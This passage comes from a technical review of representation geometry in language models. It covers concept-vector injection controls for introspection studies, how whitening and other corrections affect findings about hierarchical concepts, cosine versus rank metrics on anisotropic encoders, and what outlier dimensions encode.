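Aparin and Gaintseva found the same in their steering experiments. They turned part of a steered activation by a further 11 degrees, without changing its length or its cosine with the concept direction. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21% when they turned it towards random directions and by 32 to 43% when they turned it towards high-variance directions. Each figure comes from only two test cases, but the difference has the expected sign.

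The geometry of concept vectors suggests that the problem could be serious for introspection studies. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues computed the direction that separates concepts the model often detects from those it rarely detects. This direction nearly coincided with the first principal component of the 500 concept vectors (cosine 0.97). That component holds 18.4% of their variance, so a typical concept vector has a cosine of roughly 0.4 or −0.4 with it. A random vector in the model's 5,376 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with it. A random vector of the same length as a concept vector therefore shifts the activation about 30 times less along a direction that matters for detection.

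This direction is only part of the mechanism. When Macar and colleagues took the vectors for well-detected concepts and replaced their component along this direction with that of a poorly detected concept, detection fell from 66% to 39%. Replacing everything except that component lowered it to 44%. But isotropic noise could also have only a small component along the other relevant directions.

A covariance-matched control would draw random vectors with the covariance of many concept vectors and scale them to the same length as the concept vectors. These random vectors would disturb the model along the same directions as real concepts do, without representing any particular word. If the model reported them as often as real concepts, detection would not depend on an injected meaning. None of the three controls with isotropic vectors can rule out that possibility.

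Lindsey's reversed concept vectors come close to such a control. Reversing a vector keeps its length and the line it lies on, so a set of reversed vectors has the same covariance as the original set. At strength 4, reversed vectors led the model to report an injection about as effectively as concept vectors did, although the words it named followed no discernible pattern. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in each pair, in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23% of these pairs, compared with 3% of pairs of poorly detected concepts. The simpler explanation is that detection responds to large disturbances of either sign along certain directions, though reversed vectors may have meanings that nobody has identified.

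At least for most of these models, size alone does not explain why a vector is detected, but the controls do not show that a vector needs a meaning to be detected. Naming the concept is better evidence that the vector's content affects the answer, because a general signal that something is unusual could not identify the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had Qwen choose from a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end of the network. Under the prompt that best supported identification, the choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the injected concept, although the model never identified two of the nine. They acknowledge that this may show only that the injected content was still present when the model read the list, not that the model recognized it as an intrusion.

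## Can correcting the geometry mislead too?

Each correction for uneven geometry changes which vectors count as similar, so it can also produce misleading findings. Centring, standardization and whitening are reversible if the activations vary in every direction. An unpenalized linear probe performs equally well before and after them, but cosines and distances change because directions receive different weights. Scaling to length 1, removing top components and replacing coordinates with their ranks delete information that no later analysis can recover.

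Either kind of correction can remove what a researcher wants to study. Centring English and French activations separately deletes any constant difference between the two languages, so they seem to overlap more than they do. Standardization gives a coordinate that contains only faint noise as much weight as one that tracks the topic. In BERT, separator tokens get large attention weights but have short transformed vectors, and scaling these vectors to length 1 would make the separators look influential again. Ranking turns (0.001, 0.002, 50) into (1, 2, 3) and (0.002, 0.001, 500) into (2, 1, 3). The swap between two negligible coordinates lowers the rank correlation to 0.5, while the tenfold difference in the large coordinate disappears.

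### A geometry that depends on whitening

The most instructive dispute concerns whitening. A language model gives token y the logit λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's row of the output matrix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a "causal inner product" for measuring angles between such vectors. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, implemented it by whitening the output vectors over the whole vocabulary:

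g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ).

To match, they replaced λ with ℓ = C^(1/2) λ. The logit becomes ℓ · g(y) = λ · γ(y) − λ · μ, and since the last term is the same for every token, the predicted probabilities don't change. The same would be true if they had used any other invertible matrix instead of C^(−1/2). We therefore cannot tell from the model's predictions which matrix is right, although the angles depend on that choice.

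Park and colleagues took nested categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. For each category they estimated a vector from its words' whitened output vectors, using a variant of the linear discriminant described in the section on probing. Moving an activation towards "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. From this they derived that a child category's vector is its parent's plus a perpendicular part:

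ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The cosines between these two vectors were close to 0 in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. In Gemma, they were not close to 0 when Park and colleagues centred the output vectors without whitening them, so the finding depends on whitening. Sets of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile also formed simplices, which are shapes like triangles and tetrahedra with one corner per category.

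### The same pictures from nonsense

Two forum posts challenged these results. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* replaced the animals with five categories of unrelated things, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and produced similar plots. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also produced similar plots from a random, untrained output matrix.

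High dimensionality is part of the explanation. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular by default. Simplices are just as easy to obtain, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do.

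The longer post illustrates the effect of whitening with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. If whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular and equally long, they can serve as the coordinate axes. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). With token vectors of length 1, the category vectors are

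ℓ_blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

ℓ_lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

ℓ_nant = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

ℓ_blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with ℓ_lant and of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 with itself. So ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) is 0, as for birds and animals, and ℓ_blegg is also perpendicular to ℓ_nant − ℓ_lant. The hierarchy passes the test although its categories are arbitrary. Strictly, the six token vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another, because centring leaves them only five dimensions, but these relations still hold.

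The same arithmetic works for larger categories. If a parent category has n words whose vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length d, the average of all n vectors has a dot product of d/n with itself and with the average of any subset. The parent's average is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the child's average and its own whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

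### What the critics' plots leave standing

The nonsense categories don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems are conditional. If a vector raises the probability of a category without changing the balance among its members, certain angles follow. For the result about simplices, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a summary by the same team, also requires that some activations can produce each possible set of probabilities for the categories. The theorems don't imply that only meaningful categories have such vectors. But the nonsense categories do show that these shapes are poor evidence that a model uses a hierarchy.

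The plots are also weak evidence for either side. One commenter pointed out that the horizontal axis came from the words of all categories, including the category used for the vertical axis, so words in that category would land in the upper right whatever they meant. After rereading the code, the commenter added that it seemed to subtract the vertical axis's component along the horizontal axis, which would make the two axes perpendicular by construction.

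The critics had also objected that joy and sadness looked perpendicular although they are opposites. Park replied that the critics' plot contained no vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the standard deviation for random directions. A positive value is plausible because some contexts make words for both emotions more likely.

Another commenter repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those for animals. Length can therefore separate real categories from random sets of tokens when angles do not. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors, each with squared length 2,048, has length 4.5. If the vectors instead had an average pairwise cosine of 0.05, that length would be 11.

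### Which baselines can settle it?

Park agreed that the first version lacked sufficient baselines, and the team added several. One replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosines far from 0. This shows that not every pair of category vectors passes the test, but it cannot distinguish real hierarchies from bleggs. If a category's vector z and a random parent's vector p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between z − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. An unrelated parent therefore fails the test even if all the words are meaningless.

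A better baseline shuffled the output vectors among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps the nesting. The cosines stayed close to 0, as the arithmetic predicts. Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by estimating each category's vector from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category. The shuffled cosines dropped to about −0.2, while the original ones stayed close to 0. If word vectors are perpendicular and the child category has a quarter to a half of the parent's words, the expected cosine is −0.16 to −0.24, which is enough to explain the shuffled result.

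The original vectors pass this test because words in a real category share a component, so the average of one sample of animals is similar to the average of another. Park and colleagues also tested this by estimating each vector from 70% of a category's words and projecting the remaining 30% onto it. On a scale where category members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1, but close to 0 after shuffling. This is good evidence that the categories are real, but weaker evidence that the perpendicular structure has a special role. If the children together contain exactly the parent's words and each vector is a plain average, the differences between the child and parent vectors, weighted by each child's number of words, add up to zero. Their dot products with the parent vector therefore have a weighted average of 0 in any embedding, and only the scatter around 0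 is informative.

An intervention that Park and colleagues report provides less evidence than it seems to. Adding a vector of length 1 for "animal rather than plant" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The change for each pair of words is the same in every text, so it follows from the output vectors alone. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so moving along an unrelated direction should change the difference between two random words' logits by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The measured standard deviation for mammals and reptiles was 1.22, so an arbitrary direction could have had equally small side effects.

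### Word statistics can produce the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. They built word vectors from a formula in which how often two words appear together falls exponentially with their distance in WordNet. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to 0, as in Gemma, although the model contained no transformer and no mechanism for hierarchies. In a baseline with shuffled parents, the cosine was far from 0, but that would also happen with meaningless categories.

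Another of their predictions is a better test. The largest component that contrasts words should separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and the next ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's output vectors matched this order much better than vectors shuffled among words did. This held both with and without whitening, so the finding that meaning shapes the output vectors does not depend on the correction.

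*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats a near-zero causal inner product as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. But unrelated vectors also produce values near zero, so such a result needs a comparison with shuffled words, much like the shuffled captions used to test similarity between networks. Park and colleagues note that their way of estimating the inner product works only for the final layer, so it does not justify whitening activations in other layers.

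### Does cosine need replacing?

Some researchers replace cosine similarity with another measure instead of transforming the vectors. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, which are models that turn a text into one vector. The seven datasets covered sentence similarity, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another. Parupudi scored each measure by the rank correlation between its similarities and the labels, and called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance.

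| Result | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Average gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Cosine's score after removing ten top components | 0.417 | about 0.588 |

On crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of coordinates raised the score by 0.053. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, raised it by 0.028. Both measures limit the influence of a single very large coordinate. Scaling all vectors to length 1 first hardly changed the gains, so they do not come from length. The dot product, which uses length, scored 0.082 below cosine across all encoders.

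The share of variance in the largest coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain. Excluding GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, lowered the linear correlation to 0.91. Training does not fully determine which encoders are crowded. E5-Mistral is crowded even though it was trained to optimize cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT is well spread without such training.

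A researcher can therefore keep cosine for a well-spread encoder. For a crowded one, removing top components raised cosine's score by 0.093, more than the 0.055 gained by switching to the best alternative measure. Standardization is another option, and it often helped more than ranking in the earlier tests against human ratings of words. But these tests all compare similarities with labels, and a measure can match labels well without reflecting what the model uses.

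### Removing the largest components

Mu and Viswanath proposed removing top components from word embeddings in 2018, under the name "all-but-the-top". If u₁, …, uₖ are the k components with the most variance, each of length 1, the method replaces x with

x − (u₁ · x) u₁ − … − (uₖ · x) uₖ.

Parupudi tested whether these directions cause the problems with cosine. On crowded encoders, removing one component reduced the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%, removing five by 76%, and removing ten by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10%. In GPT-2, the advantage fell from 0.148 to 0.016 when the top ten components were removed, but was 0.21 when ten random directions were removed. So the improvement comes specifically from removing the dominant directions.

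On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because the leading directions contained useful information. The top components of the crowded encoders may also carry information, even though removing them improved the score, because a direction can make cosine less sensitive to differences in meaning and still encode something else.

### What is in the extreme coordinates?

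*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) replaced a trained classifier with a threshold on a single coordinate. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A threshold on BERT's largest outlier dimension lowered performance by 22.3% compared with the full classifier, but a threshold on the fifth largest lowered it by only 0.6%. Coordinates with higher variance tended to perform better. Deleting the most variable coordinates could therefore remove the information a researcher is probing for.

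Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, looked for information about particular subjects in single coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on 50 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Zeroing the coordinate that hurt accuracy most in each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B. These drops are exaggerated because they chose each coordinate using the same questions on which they measured the drop. When they instead chose the coordinate with the largest average activation on separate questions, zeroing it still lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on average.

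These drops do not show what information the coordinates carry. In one biology question, coordinate 334 of Gemma was 2,048 on the start marker, 147 on "biology" and 138 on "Krebs", so setting it to zero also removes a massive activation. Replacing it with its average at each position, as in the earlier LLaMA2 experiment, would help separate its role on the start marker from any information it carries about the topic.

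Roh and colleagues also examined which tokens produce the highest values. For coordinate 334, 84% of the top 100 tokens in biology questions were biological terms, and 53% of those in mathematics questions were mathematical. What these percentages show depends on how common such terms are in the questions. Comparing the two subjects gives more direct evidence. Coordinates 682 and 1261 were unusually large far more often for biology, and 987 and 1046 for mathematics, with differences of over 30 percentage points.

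Extreme coordinates can therefore contain information about the task or topic, as well as push predictions towards common words in some models' last layers. Standardizing these coordinates is a safer first step than deleting them because it reduces their weight in a similarity score without erasing them.

### Matching the correction to the question

The controls below would reveal whether a correction has removed the relevant information or created the result.

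| Question | Suitable correction | Control that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which words have similar meanings? | Standardize, then use cosine | Check agreement with human ratings that played no part in choosing the correction |
| Which texts are similar, according to a crowded encoder? | Remove a few top components or compare ranks | Remove as many random directions, and probe the deleted components for the property of interest |
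| Do two languages or groups of texts differ? | Subtract one mean computed from both groups | Subtract separate means, and see whether the difference was only a constant offset |
| Do a model's output vectors reflect a hierarchy of concepts? | Whiten the output vectors | Shuffle vectors among words, break the nesting, test held-out words and repeat without whitening |
| Does a layer respond to an activation's direction? | Apply the model's own normalization, including the gain | Exchange lengths between tokens while keeping directions, and measure the change in output |
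| Does an outlier dimension carry information about a text? | Keep the coordinate and standardize it | Replace it with its average at each position, then with its value from another text |
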